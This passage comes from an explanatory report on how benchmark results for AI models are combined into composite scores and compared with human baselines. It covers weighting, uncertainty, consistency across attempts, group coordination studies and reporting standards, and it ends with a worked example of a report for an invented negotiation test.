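pᵢ = wᵢ exp(−((xᵢ − m) / b)²), rescaled so that all pᵢ add up to 1

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here wᵢ is the share of questions in group *i*, xᵢ is the model's accuracy in that group, *m* is its overall accuracy, and *b* is based on how far the groups' accuracies typically lie from their median. HARMONY ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when a few groups dominate, either because they contain most of the questions or because the model's accuracy in the others is far from its overall accuracy.

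The researchers applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families. They then removed overly similar questions to make each benchmark more balanced. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the reading test BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA. This difference may be partly because the procedure removed more questions (up to half) from benchmarks with lower HARMONY.

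HARMONY can be high even when the category scores are far apart. Model A, with scores of 80 and 20, would get a perfect HARMONY of 1 if the two categories were the same size, because both scores are equally far from the mean. With three equal groups, accuracies of 30, 60 and 90 give the same value, 0.98, as accuracies of 50, 60 and 70, because *b* grows with the gaps between scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present HARMONY as an addition to the category results, not a replacement for them.

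### Can theory supply the right weights?

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, derive the best weights from the effect that a benchmark has on AI developers. In their model, developers spend money to raise their score, so the weights influence what they improve. For a single item, the best weight is

v = w × x / (x + rs)

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily developers can improve at it, *s* is the noise in the score, and *r* is how strongly developers avoid risk. If *rs* equals *x*, the item should get half the weight that its value alone would justify. An equal weight for every item is right only if the items are equally valuable and equally affected by noise and difficulty of improvement.

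To apply the theory, Haupt and colleagues estimated value from a survey of what workers want from AI. For each of 52 mathematics items, they found a general-knowledge item that served workers' wishes better. They also found that HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after adjusting for difficulty. But the estimates of noise and improvability come from small models, and the survey covers only workers. They did not calculate a final set of weights, which would also require a value for *r*. Their formula makes the assumptions behind a set of weights explicit, but people who value different things will still choose different weights.

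### When a composite is useful

The simplest argument for a composite is that it reduces noise. If a model's true success rate in a category is 50%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If it answers 100 such questions in each of four categories, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 2.5 points. A composite can therefore detect an overall difference that the separate categories are too noisy to show. It also gives a single trend to follow over time, if the weights, questions and scaling stay the same. Even BenchHub describes total scores as vital for tracking progress.

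Composites work best when the abilities they combine are strongly correlated. If models that do better in one category usually do better in the others, most sets of weights produce similar rankings. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared the plain mean with other weighted means, the geometric mean and several kinds of average rank on a set of image tasks. The rankings agreed closely, and the study concluded that the plain mean was fairly robust.

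That argument is weaker for comparisons between people and models. Psychologists have long found that people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in others, so a composite can summarise a person reasonably well. GPT-5's profile, with 100% for mathematics and 0% for memory storage, doesn't follow this pattern. A composite that works for ranking people may therefore be misleading when used to rank a model among them.

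A single scale may not capture ability, even when comparing only models. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the percentage of correct answers with an estimate of ability that accounts for each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. This estimate predicted models' ranks on related benchmarks better than plain accuracy did. But one scale for all six benchmarks worked worse than a separate scale for each.

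A composite score is a reasonable way to rank participants whose overall scores are far apart and who have similar strengths and weaknesses. It works poorly when the leader is behind in some categories, especially if the user needs one of those categories.

### Testing a ranking against other weights

Readers can check most published rankings themselves if they have the category scores. The procedure below uses models A and B as its example.

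1. Before looking at the results, decide what the ranking is for and which weights would be reasonable. Somebody who needs both prediction and coordination might allow each category between one third and two thirds of the total.
2. Compare the category profiles. If one participant is ahead in every category, no choice of weights can reverse the order, and neither can any other method in the table of composites. GPT-4.1's lead over beginners in the wargame benchmark is of this kind.
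3. If the profiles cross, give as much weight as the range allows to the categories where the leader does worst. A's lead over B is 70*w* − 30 points, where *w* is the weight of prediction. It runs from −6.7 to +16.7 within the chosen range, so A's first place does not survive.
4. Report the weight at which the order changes, here 43% for prediction. With many categories, a computer can also draw thousands of random weights and count how often each participant leads. A leads for 71% of the weights between one third and two thirds, but this doesn't mean that A has a 71% chance of being better.
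5. Repeat the comparison with a different mean and a different human group, and leave out one category at a time. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for data from wearable devices, reports checks of this sort. Its top three models stayed the same under every combination of reference model and scaling limits.
6. Draw new samples from the questions and the human participants, with replacement, and recalculate the scores. A lead that survives every reasonable set of weights may still be due to chance.

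On the 17 benchmarks in Fourati's appendix, the weight check shows that GPT-5.1's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is fragile and Gemini 3 Pro's is solid. GPT-5.1 beats Claude on 13 of the benchmarks, but it would lose its lead in the arithmetic mean if the screen-reading test counted twice as much as each of the others. Gemini 3 Pro beats both models on every benchmark except one coding test, and Claude would overtake it only if that test counted more than 260 times as much as each of the others.

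## Are human groups more consistent than models?

Testing whether a ranking holds under different category weights requires each participant's score in every category. Researchers usually publish these scores for each model, but for people they often publish only group averages. These averages make individuals look more consistent across categories than they are, as in the wargame benchmark.

Researchers use "inconsistent" for at least four kinds of variation, and each takes different data to measure.

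| Variation between | Example | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| People | One player scores 90 and another scores 40 | Every person's total score |
| Repeated runs | A model solves a problem once and fails it the next time | Several attempts at the same item under the same conditions |
| Wordings | A player's answer changes when someone rephrases the question | Several versions of each item |
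| Categories | A player scores 90 at prediction and 50 at coordination | Each participant's category profile |

Variation in one subject's repeated answers can't stand in for variation among people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that the differences among a model's answers can be read as one subject answering repeatedly or as random draws from the whole human population. It cites a study by Mei and colleagues in which a model's answers to several games were, on average, more probable under the human data than people's own answers.

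A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if its answers vary less than theirs. Suppose 60% of people choose one option, 30% another and 10% a third. A model that always picks the most popular option matches 60% of people, while a randomly chosen person matches 46% on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Running such a model a hundred times would not show how much people differ. The problem may be growing, since the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) concludes that models become more deterministic as they become more capable.

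### Why a group average looks even

Averaging over people lets one person's strength compensate for another's weakness, so a group can look more consistent than its members. If four people take a test with four categories, each might score 90 in three categories and 50 in the other, with no two people sharing a weak category. The group's average is then (90 + 90 + 90 + 50) / 4 = 80 in every category, a flat profile even though each member has a 40-point gap. A model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 50 has the same mean and is as uneven as each of the four people, but it looks erratic beside their average.

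Individual people also perform unevenly across tests. Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, analysed 444 adults' scores on six tests, including tests of planning and judgment. The gap between a person's highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.47 to 5.20, apparently in standard deviations. Such gaps can cancel out in a group average. In *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?*, university students as a group had no systematic difference between verbal and non-verbal reasoning, but many individuals had large gaps in one direction or the other. Across all the abilities tested, gaps reached 50 points on a scale where one standard deviation is 15. All of these students had learning disorders, so their profiles may be more uneven than most.

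An even group profile is not evidence that the individuals in the group score evenly across categories. To find out whether they do, researchers need each person's score in every category. They can then calculate the gap between each person's best and worst categories and see where the model's gap falls among the human gaps.

People and models should also answer the same number of questions per category, because shorter tests produce larger gaps between categories by chance. If someone's true success rate were 80% in all four categories, their best and worst category scores would differ by about 25 points on average with ten questions per category, but by only about 8 points with a hundred.

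### Which number stands for the group

Suppose nine people score 40 on a test, one scores 90, and a model scores 60. Whether the model outperforms the people depends on how the researcher summarises their ten scores.

| Summary of the group | Human result | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45 | 15 points ahead |
| Median | 40 | 20 points ahead |
| Percentile | – | Beats nine of ten |
| Best member | 90 | 30 points behind |
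| Solved by at least one person | 90 to 100 | 30 to 40 points behind |

The mean is the expected score of a random member, though nobody in this group scored near 45. The percentile is the share of people whom the model outperforms. It is easy to understand but imprecise in a small sample, because a model that beats nine people out of ten could plausibly beat anywhere from about 55% to almost 100% of the population they come from.

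The best member is the right comparison for an organisation that can identify its strongest person in advance and give them the work. The top scorer among many people on a single test was probably partly lucky, and would tend to score lower on a second test.

"Solved by at least one person" counts a question as correct if any member of the group answered it correctly. If the nine weaker people solved only questions that the strongest also solved, the group scores 90%. If everyone's successes are independent, it scores 1 − 0.6⁹ × 0.1, or 99.9%. No individual scored that high, and a team could do so only by recognising the right answer whenever one member had it. The measure is useful for showing that people can solve the questions, which is what ARC Prize's 100% for people means. A fair comparison on this measure would also give the model ten attempts at each question.

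### How uncertain is the difference?

A gap between a model and a group can be due to the choice of questions or the choice of people. If both sides answer the same *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between the model's score and the mean of *k* people is approximately

standard error = √(s_q² / *n* + s_p² / *k*)

To find s_q, subtract the percentage of people who solved each question from the model's success rate on it, and take the standard deviation of these differences. The other term, s_p, is the standard deviation of the people's total scores. (The formula counts a little random noise twice, so it errs slightly on the side of caution.)

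The formula needs both terms because the test's designers could have written other questions and recruited other people. A researcher can leave out the second term when claiming only that a model beat these four experts, but not when making a claim about experts in general.

Suppose four experts score 70, 76, 84 and 90 on a 100-question test, and a model scores 70. The experts' mean is 80 and their standard deviation is 8.8. If s_q is 45, the standard error is √(45² / 100 + 8.8² / 4), or 6.3 points. With so few experts, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction, so the model could be anywhere from 24 points worse than such experts to 4 points better.

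Adding questions can reduce the standard error only so far. With 10,000 questions, it would still be 4.4, because there would be only four experts. With 40 equally varied experts and the original 100 questions, the interval would run from about 1 to 19 points worse, enough to conclude that the experts are better.

Repeating the same questions is no substitute for adding new ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If the 10,140 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.47 points. The researchers report 1.91, about four times as much, because they treat the tasks as the sample and group the 20 attempts at each task. Opus 5's lead of 1.1 points over GPT-5.4 is smaller than that standard error.

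### Groups that must add up to a number

Some tests measure a group's joint performance instead of averaging its members' scores. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, used a game in which a computer picks a target from 51 to 100. In each round, every player names a number from 0 to 50 without communicating, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to the target. After a failed round, the players learn whether their sum was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much. A game lasts at most 15 rounds.

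The human results come from *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, where Roberts and Goldstone (2011) tested 106 undergraduates in 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. Each group played ten games. Maini and colleagues repeated all 18 sessions with models from 2024 and 2025, using the same group sizes and targets. In most conditions, a group consisted of copies of one model. The table shows the mean number of rounds in games with exact feedback, counting each unsolved game as 15 rounds.

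| Group | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.34 | 8.72 | 11.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking step by step | 5.02 | 8.40 | 12.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking step by step | 5.37 | 8.08 | 12.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.23 | 11.36 | 11.55 |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.33 | 15.00 | 15.00 |

People clearly did better than Llama 3.3, but their results are hard to distinguish from those of DeepSeek-V3.1. Players in a group react to one another, so the sample is 18 groups rather than 106 people, and only four of them were large. In small groups, people and DeepSeek-V3.1 differed by 0.68 rounds, little more than the standard error of about 0.6 implied by the published standard deviations.

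When players learned only the direction of their error, whether models were faster than people depends on which paper supplies the human baseline. Roberts and Goldstone report means of 6.78, 9.78 and 11.95 rounds for small, medium and large groups. Maini and colleagues report 9.29, 10.84 and 12.85 for what should be the same sessions. Models were faster in 13 of 24 comparisons (eight model conditions at three group sizes) against Maini and colleagues' figures, including all eight for small groups, but in only three against Roberts and Goldstone's. Different treatment of unsolved games can't explain the gap for small groups, because Maini and colleagues' average for solved games alone is 8.45 rounds, still above 6.78. The two papers nearly agree on the human results when players got exact feedback, so comparisons under that condition are safer to use.

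The clearest contrast is that the models changed their numbers in almost every round, while people changed theirs less often as they approached the target, especially in larger groups. With exact feedback, 4% of people in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups kept one number for an entire game, but no model player did. Keeping the same number can help because if three players learn that their sum is 30 too low and each adds 30, their new sum is 60 too high.

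Maini and colleagues also measured how strongly each group as a whole corrected its errors. A value of −1 means that the change in the group's sum exactly cancels the error. People averaged −0.77 and models −1.39, so after an error of 30, a typical human group would still be off by about 7, while a typical model group would overshoot by almost 12.

This volatility is change within a single game, so it is separate from the four kinds of variation above. Model groups could be volatile within games and still produce very uniform results. Llama 3.3 failed every game, so its standard deviation across medium-sized groups was 0, compared with 1.69 for people.

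People also learned more from one game to the next. With exact feedback, they needed 0.57 fewer rounds with each additional game (95% interval 0.04 to 1.12). Most models showed no clear trend, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse when told to think step by step. Part of this difference may come from the software that ran the models. With step-by-step prompts, it kept the models' earlier guesses but removed the reasoning behind them, whereas people could remember their own reasoning. A group that fails every game also shows no trend in the number of rounds, even if its misses are getting smaller.

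Roberts and Goldstone's analysis suggests that differences between people can make a group work better. In large groups, each person's reactions became steadier over the rounds, and groups whose members differed more from one another finished sooner. Some players said they had stopped adjusting near the target because they assumed someone else would. The evidence is a correlation across four groups. Variety alone may not be enough, since mixing different models in a group did not improve results.

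Training can change how volatile a language model is. Maini and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number when it had a sensible reason to. This raised its chance of doing so from almost 0 to almost 100%, and groups using versions from the middle of that range often solved the most games. Too much stability is also a problem, because a group can't correct its sum if no player changes its number.

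### Success on every attempt

A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts may solve the same 60% of tasks every time, or it may have a 60% chance on each task. In eight attempts per task, the first model would succeed every time on 60% of the tasks and the second on only 1.7% (0.6⁸). The average cannot tell these models apart, so some researchers report how often a model succeeds on all of *k* attempts, written pass^k. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, estimates it from eight attempts per task:

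pass^k for one task = C(*c*, *k*) / C(8, *k*)

Here *c* is the number of successes, and C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. The score is the average over all tasks. For a task with six successes, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^8 is 0. To read the result as the chance that *k* new attempts would all succeed, we have to assume that attempts are independent and conditions don't change.

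Rankings of models can reverse when a task counts as solved only if every attempt succeeds, rather than at least one. In one setting of *Bank-World*, Grok solved 20 of the 25 tasks at least once, Gemini 19 and Opus 17. But Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts, Grok one and Gemini none. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both succeeded in 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 succeeded on all eight attempts for 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 for almost none.

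Li and colleagues gave models 20 attempts at each task. Opus 5's score fell from 66.5% to 47.5% when all 20 had to succeed, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents attempted 50 tasks five times each. They passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. The average score hardly changed between runs because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

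High consistency does not by itself mean good performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and scored their consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. A model that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways.

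### The same question in other words

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested 34 models, all now old, on the original and reworded questions. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15–30% of the questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but the models' ranking barely changed (the rank correlation was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks).

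Rewording questions can change how models compare with people even if the models' ranking stays the same. If rewording lowers every model's score by five points, a model that was three points above the human baseline falls below it. Lunardi and colleagues tested only models, so it is unknown whether people's scores would also fall. Some changes in the models' answers may be reasonable, because automatic paraphrases can alter a question's meaning.

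The effect of wording varies between strategy games. In Alekseenko and colleagues' guessing game, replacing words with synonyms moved GPT-4o mini from one side of the professionals' average to the other. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), presenting a game about contributions to a common fund as a community project hardly changed how much Llama 3.3 contributed, which was 93.5% of its money under the original wording and 94% under the new one. The new wording was run only once, so the study could have missed a small effect.

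Adding information is a larger change than rewording. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which two players each want the other to give way. Equilibrium play rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, and choices that maximised total benefit fell by 10.6 points. A model that changes its choice after learning the payoffs may be using the new information.

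### How consistent is one person?

A researcher can rerun a model with no memory of the task, but a person remembers the first attempt, so a different answer the second time may reflect learning. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, studied 394 students who played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. They classified the students by their strategies and their beliefs about other players, and found more level-2 and fewer level-1 players in the last game than in the first. People also vary for reasons other than learning. The review *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* finds substantial evidence that one person's performance fluctuates, though most of that evidence concerns basic processes such as reaction time.

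Researchers can avoid the memory problem by giving people similar games instead of identical ones. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated the reasoning level of the same players in four matrix games and six two-person guessing games. Players' levels were moderately stable across the matrix games, but in the guessing games, a player's level in one game did not predict their level in another. Players who reasoned more deeply than others in the matrix games were also no more likely to do so in the guessing games. The overall distribution of levels was very stable across the matrix games, more so than the levels of individual players.

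## What should a comparison report, and is a human baseline always the right standard?

Readers could settle many doubts about the studies above if researchers published a few more facts about the people they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues released in August 2025, lists such facts. They wrote it for model reports, in which AI developers describe their safety tests of a new model, and specifically for tests of knowledge that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Most of what it requires of a human baseline applies equally well to games.

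### What the standard requires

Three of the standard's 28 criteria apply when there is a human baseline. Each requires a minimum for partial credit and further details for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Total number and qualifications | Method of recruitment and any bias it may introduce |
| Their results | A suitable summary statistic | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and differences between the people's test and the model's |
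| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and the time people actually spent on a typical question |

A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. Cost is an acceptable reason, preferably with a rough estimate. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of AI agents that gather and organise information from the web, has no controlled human baseline but includes a cost estimate. One attempt at each of its 110 tasks would cost $4,950, at about three hours per task and $15 an hour.

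The standard covers only disclosure, so a poor baseline can earn full credit if the report describes it completely. The minimum can also be too low for a test with several expertise tiers. For example, Yin and colleagues' wargame study roughly meets the minimum for the first criterion but doesn't give the size of any tier.

A comparison on a strategy test should report three further items. Strategy tests, unlike chemistry tests, involve opponents, so the first item is who the opponents were, whether they could adapt, and what the participants knew about them.

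A report should also state which result participants were paid for. The standard covers how researchers motivated people, but even generous pay can depend on something other than the score, as ARC Prize's did.

Finally, a report needs to include the category weights and the result under at least one other set of weights. Under the standard, developers should flag questions that count for more than others, but it has no item on how to combine category scores into a composite.

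### What three developers disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For eight of the 23 criteria they list, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, the best report met it only partly. No report met any of the other seven. For example, none included a sample question or specified which results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

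Reporting on individual tests was less complete than this combined record. For its best-reported test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 11 of 20 for o3. All three reports appeared before the standard did, so they show what developers disclosed without it to guide them. The three reviewers had helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

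The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and perhaps matched them on the other three. Readers of the original report could learn that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

One of the added baselines is a poor match. In a virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to select only one. The reviewers disclose this difference, and their figures for o3 suggest how much it matters. o3 scored 59% in the easier format and 44% in the harder one, though the questions also differed slightly. Gemini's standing against the experts is therefore doubtful. A published human score is useful only if the report also describes the test that produced it.

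### Which people for which claim

A claim about ordinary people requires a representative sample, such as the one Burnell and colleagues propose. ARC Prize tested people of varied age, income and education but did not match them to any population, so its results are a less reliable guide to how a typical adult performs.

ARC Prize paid 458 people a base rate of about $130 per session, which came to at least about $60,000. Online samples cost much less. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a proposal for experiments on group discussion, budgets $9,000 to $11,250 for 750 people to take part for an hour each. But researchers have less control over people online and may have to exclude some of them, as Csaszar and colleagues did.

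If the claim is that a model could replace professionals or advise them, the baseline should come from people who do that work, with their usual tools and enough time. Such people are expensive, and studies often use them to write the test instead of taking it. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional tasks, drew on 256 consultants, bankers, lawyers and other experts with an average of 12.9 years of experience. But experts attempted only 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch without having worked on them before, taking 1.37 hours on average. At $200 an hour, a rate used in an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, one professional attempt at all 480 tasks would cost about $130,000.

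Human baselines are even harder to obtain for long tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, has 31 tasks in its collection that last eight hours or more. It timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Such estimates can be quite inaccurate. The experts in *APEX-Agents* expected the 96 tasks to take 1.70 hours on average, 24% longer than they actually took. Having people attempt the tasks also exposed minor faults in about a tenth of them, so collecting a human baseline can improve the test as well as the comparison.

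To claim that a model is superhuman, researchers need to compare it with the best performers they can find. Recruiting them can be surprisingly cheap in a game with a world ranking. The Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer earned $1,300 from his match against Ataraxos. Management and diplomacy have no such ranking, so researchers have to judge people's skill from their employers and CVs.

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 researchers with experience at organisations such as OpenAI and NVIDIA to take a test of planning machine-learning experiments, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of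 the cost per run.

Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that the model exceeded their expert baseline, which is narrower than calling it superhuman. The best of *k* people drawn at random from a profession stands, on average, at this point in the profession's ranking:

expected percentile = 100 × *k* / (*k* + 1)

The best of two experts is at the 67th percentile and the best of three is at the 75th, so many researchers might do better. The published interval also doesn't account for the choice of experts, because it comes from resampling only the tasks and the model's runs.

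### Should people and models compete or cooperate?

Beating professionals doesn't prove that a model can advise them. Advice helps only if the professional can tell when to follow it, and a direct comparison does not test that. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should shift their attention from comparing AI against people to evaluating people working with AI.

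Their economic argument is that benchmarks influence what developers build. Developers who compete to outscore people working alone will tend to build substitutes for workers, which can lower wages and increase inequality. Competing to improve what people achieve with AI gives developers more reason to build tools that make workers productive.

They also argue that solo tests miss abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping a partner learn. They cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that training a model for the highest solo accuracy could lower the team's performance because people found it difficult to predict when a complex model would be wrong. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of labour-market tasks, recounts that Haupt and Brynjolfsson had argued for similar "centaur evaluations" in 2025.

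Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software repairs and four conditions: a person alone, a model alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record the number of repairs, the time taken, and whether people were right to accept or reject the model's suggestions. They would also test people without help before and after, to see whether they learned anything.

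This design necessarily includes the direct comparison. Suppose professionals score 60 alone, a model scores 75 alone, and the two together score 70. The team scores 10 points higher than the professionals alone, but 5 points lower than the model alone. Readers couldn't learn either difference from the team score by itself. An employer who wants to keep people in charge would be pleased with the result, while one who cares only about the score would let the model decide alone.

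Direct comparisons are also worth keeping because some strategic systems, such as programs that trade or bid by themselves, have no human partner during play. Solo tests are also faster and cheaper, and their results vary less. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and propose starting with solo tests for quick screening, then using simulated partners while developers refine a system, and real people when it approaches deployment. They warn that simulated partners probably understate human fatigue, bias and diversity.

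Team test results also depend on which people take part, perhaps even more than solo results do, because participants differ in both their knowledge of the task and their skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chen and Chan in which feedback from a model brought non-experts' writing closer to expert quality, but experts did worse when the model wrote the main draft. The result for novices may therefore be the opposite of the result for professionals.

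The argument about bad advice seems stronger than the one about jobs, because a developer could raise a team's score by building a model so capable that the person only has to approve its answers, which would also encourage replacement. Measuring what people learn and how much control they keep, as Kulveit and colleagues also propose, would reduce this problem, but only if developers cared about those measures as much as the team's score.

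### Proposals for standard summaries

Several proposals would make test results easier to compare, whether the participants are people or models. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers published results into a common format and links each score to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the scoring rule. A reader could trace a composite to the category scores behind it but would still need the weights to recalculate it.

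Reuel and colleagues applied the format to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

Their software collects information automatically because researchers seldom fill in long checklists. But it can only collect what somebody has published.

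Other proposals are simpler. *Frontier Lag* (2026) introduces seven reporting fields for academic studies of AI that could be added to existing guidelines. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, lists the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest as the minimum to report. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026.

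### A completed report for an invented test

The following example combines the standard's items on human baselines with the three additions for strategy tests. It uses an invented test in which each participant negotiates for a shipping company that shares a port with two rivals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn whether Model X could take over decisions from port negotiators |
| Test | 300 scenarios, 100 per category, with one point for the option that earns the most on average against the opponents |
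| Opponents | Two programs that imitate 200 earlier human players and do not adapt; all participants knew this |
| Novices | 60 adults without negotiating experience, from an online panel matched to the national population by age, sex and education |
| Professionals | 24 negotiators from nine firms, each with at least five years' experience; they volunteered through a trade association, so they may be keener than most |
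| Human conditions | Up to ten hours over two days, with notes and a calculator but no AI; about 1.6 minutes per scenario; hourly pay plus a bonus for each point |
| Model conditions | One fixed version, five attempts per scenario, with notes and a calculator |
| Known difference | People could remember earlier scenarios and the model could not, but neither received feedback |
| Conflicts of interest | None; a university team ran the test without money from the developer |

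At $15 an hour for novices and $200 for professionals, eight hours each would cost about $46,000 before bonuses and fees.

The next table gives the percentage of points earned, with 95% intervals that account for the choice of both scenarios and people. The main composite weights the categories equally. The second composite is for firms that rely heavily on alliances, and it gives half the weight to coalitions and a quarter to each of the other two categories.

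| Category | Novices | Professionals | Model X | Model minus novices | Model minus professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a rival | 48 (42 to 54) | 62 (56 to 68) | 78 (70 to 86) | +30 (21 to 39) | +16 (7 to 25) |
| Adapting to a new market | 44 (38 to 50) | 58 (51 to 65) | 70 (62 to 78) | +26 (17 to 35) | +12 (3 to 21) |
| Coordinating a coalition | 50 (44 to 56) | 71 (65 to 77) | 58 (49 to 67) | +8 (−1 to 17) | −13 (−22 to −4) |
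| Composite, equal weights | 47.3 (44 to 51) | 63.7 (59 to 68) | 68.7 (64 to 73) | +21 (16 to 27) | +5 (−1 to 11) |
| Composite, half on coalitions | 48.0 (44 to 52) | 65.5 (61 to 70) | 66.0 (61 to 71) | +18 (12 to 24) | +0.5 (−5.5 to 6.5) |

Individual composites have a standard deviation of 10 points among novices and 8 among professionals. The model outscored 59 of the 60 novices and 17 of the 24 professionals with equal weights, and 13 of the professionals with the second set of weights. Its lead over the professionals' average disappears when coalitions count for more than 52% of the composite.

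The report's claim could then read as follows:

> Against these two opponents, Model X chose the most profitable option more often than experienced port negotiators when predicting a rival or adapting to a new market, but less often when coordinating a coalition. It did better overall than adults without negotiating experience. The results do not show whether it is better or worse overall than the experienced negotiators.

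The headline "AI beats professional negotiators, 69 to 64" would use the same data, but it would depend on the equal weights and on a lead that could be due to chance. Calling the model "superhuman" would be wrong because nobody looked for the best negotiators. A firm considering the model as an adviser for its staff would need another experiment, since no negotiator in this one saw the model's answers.
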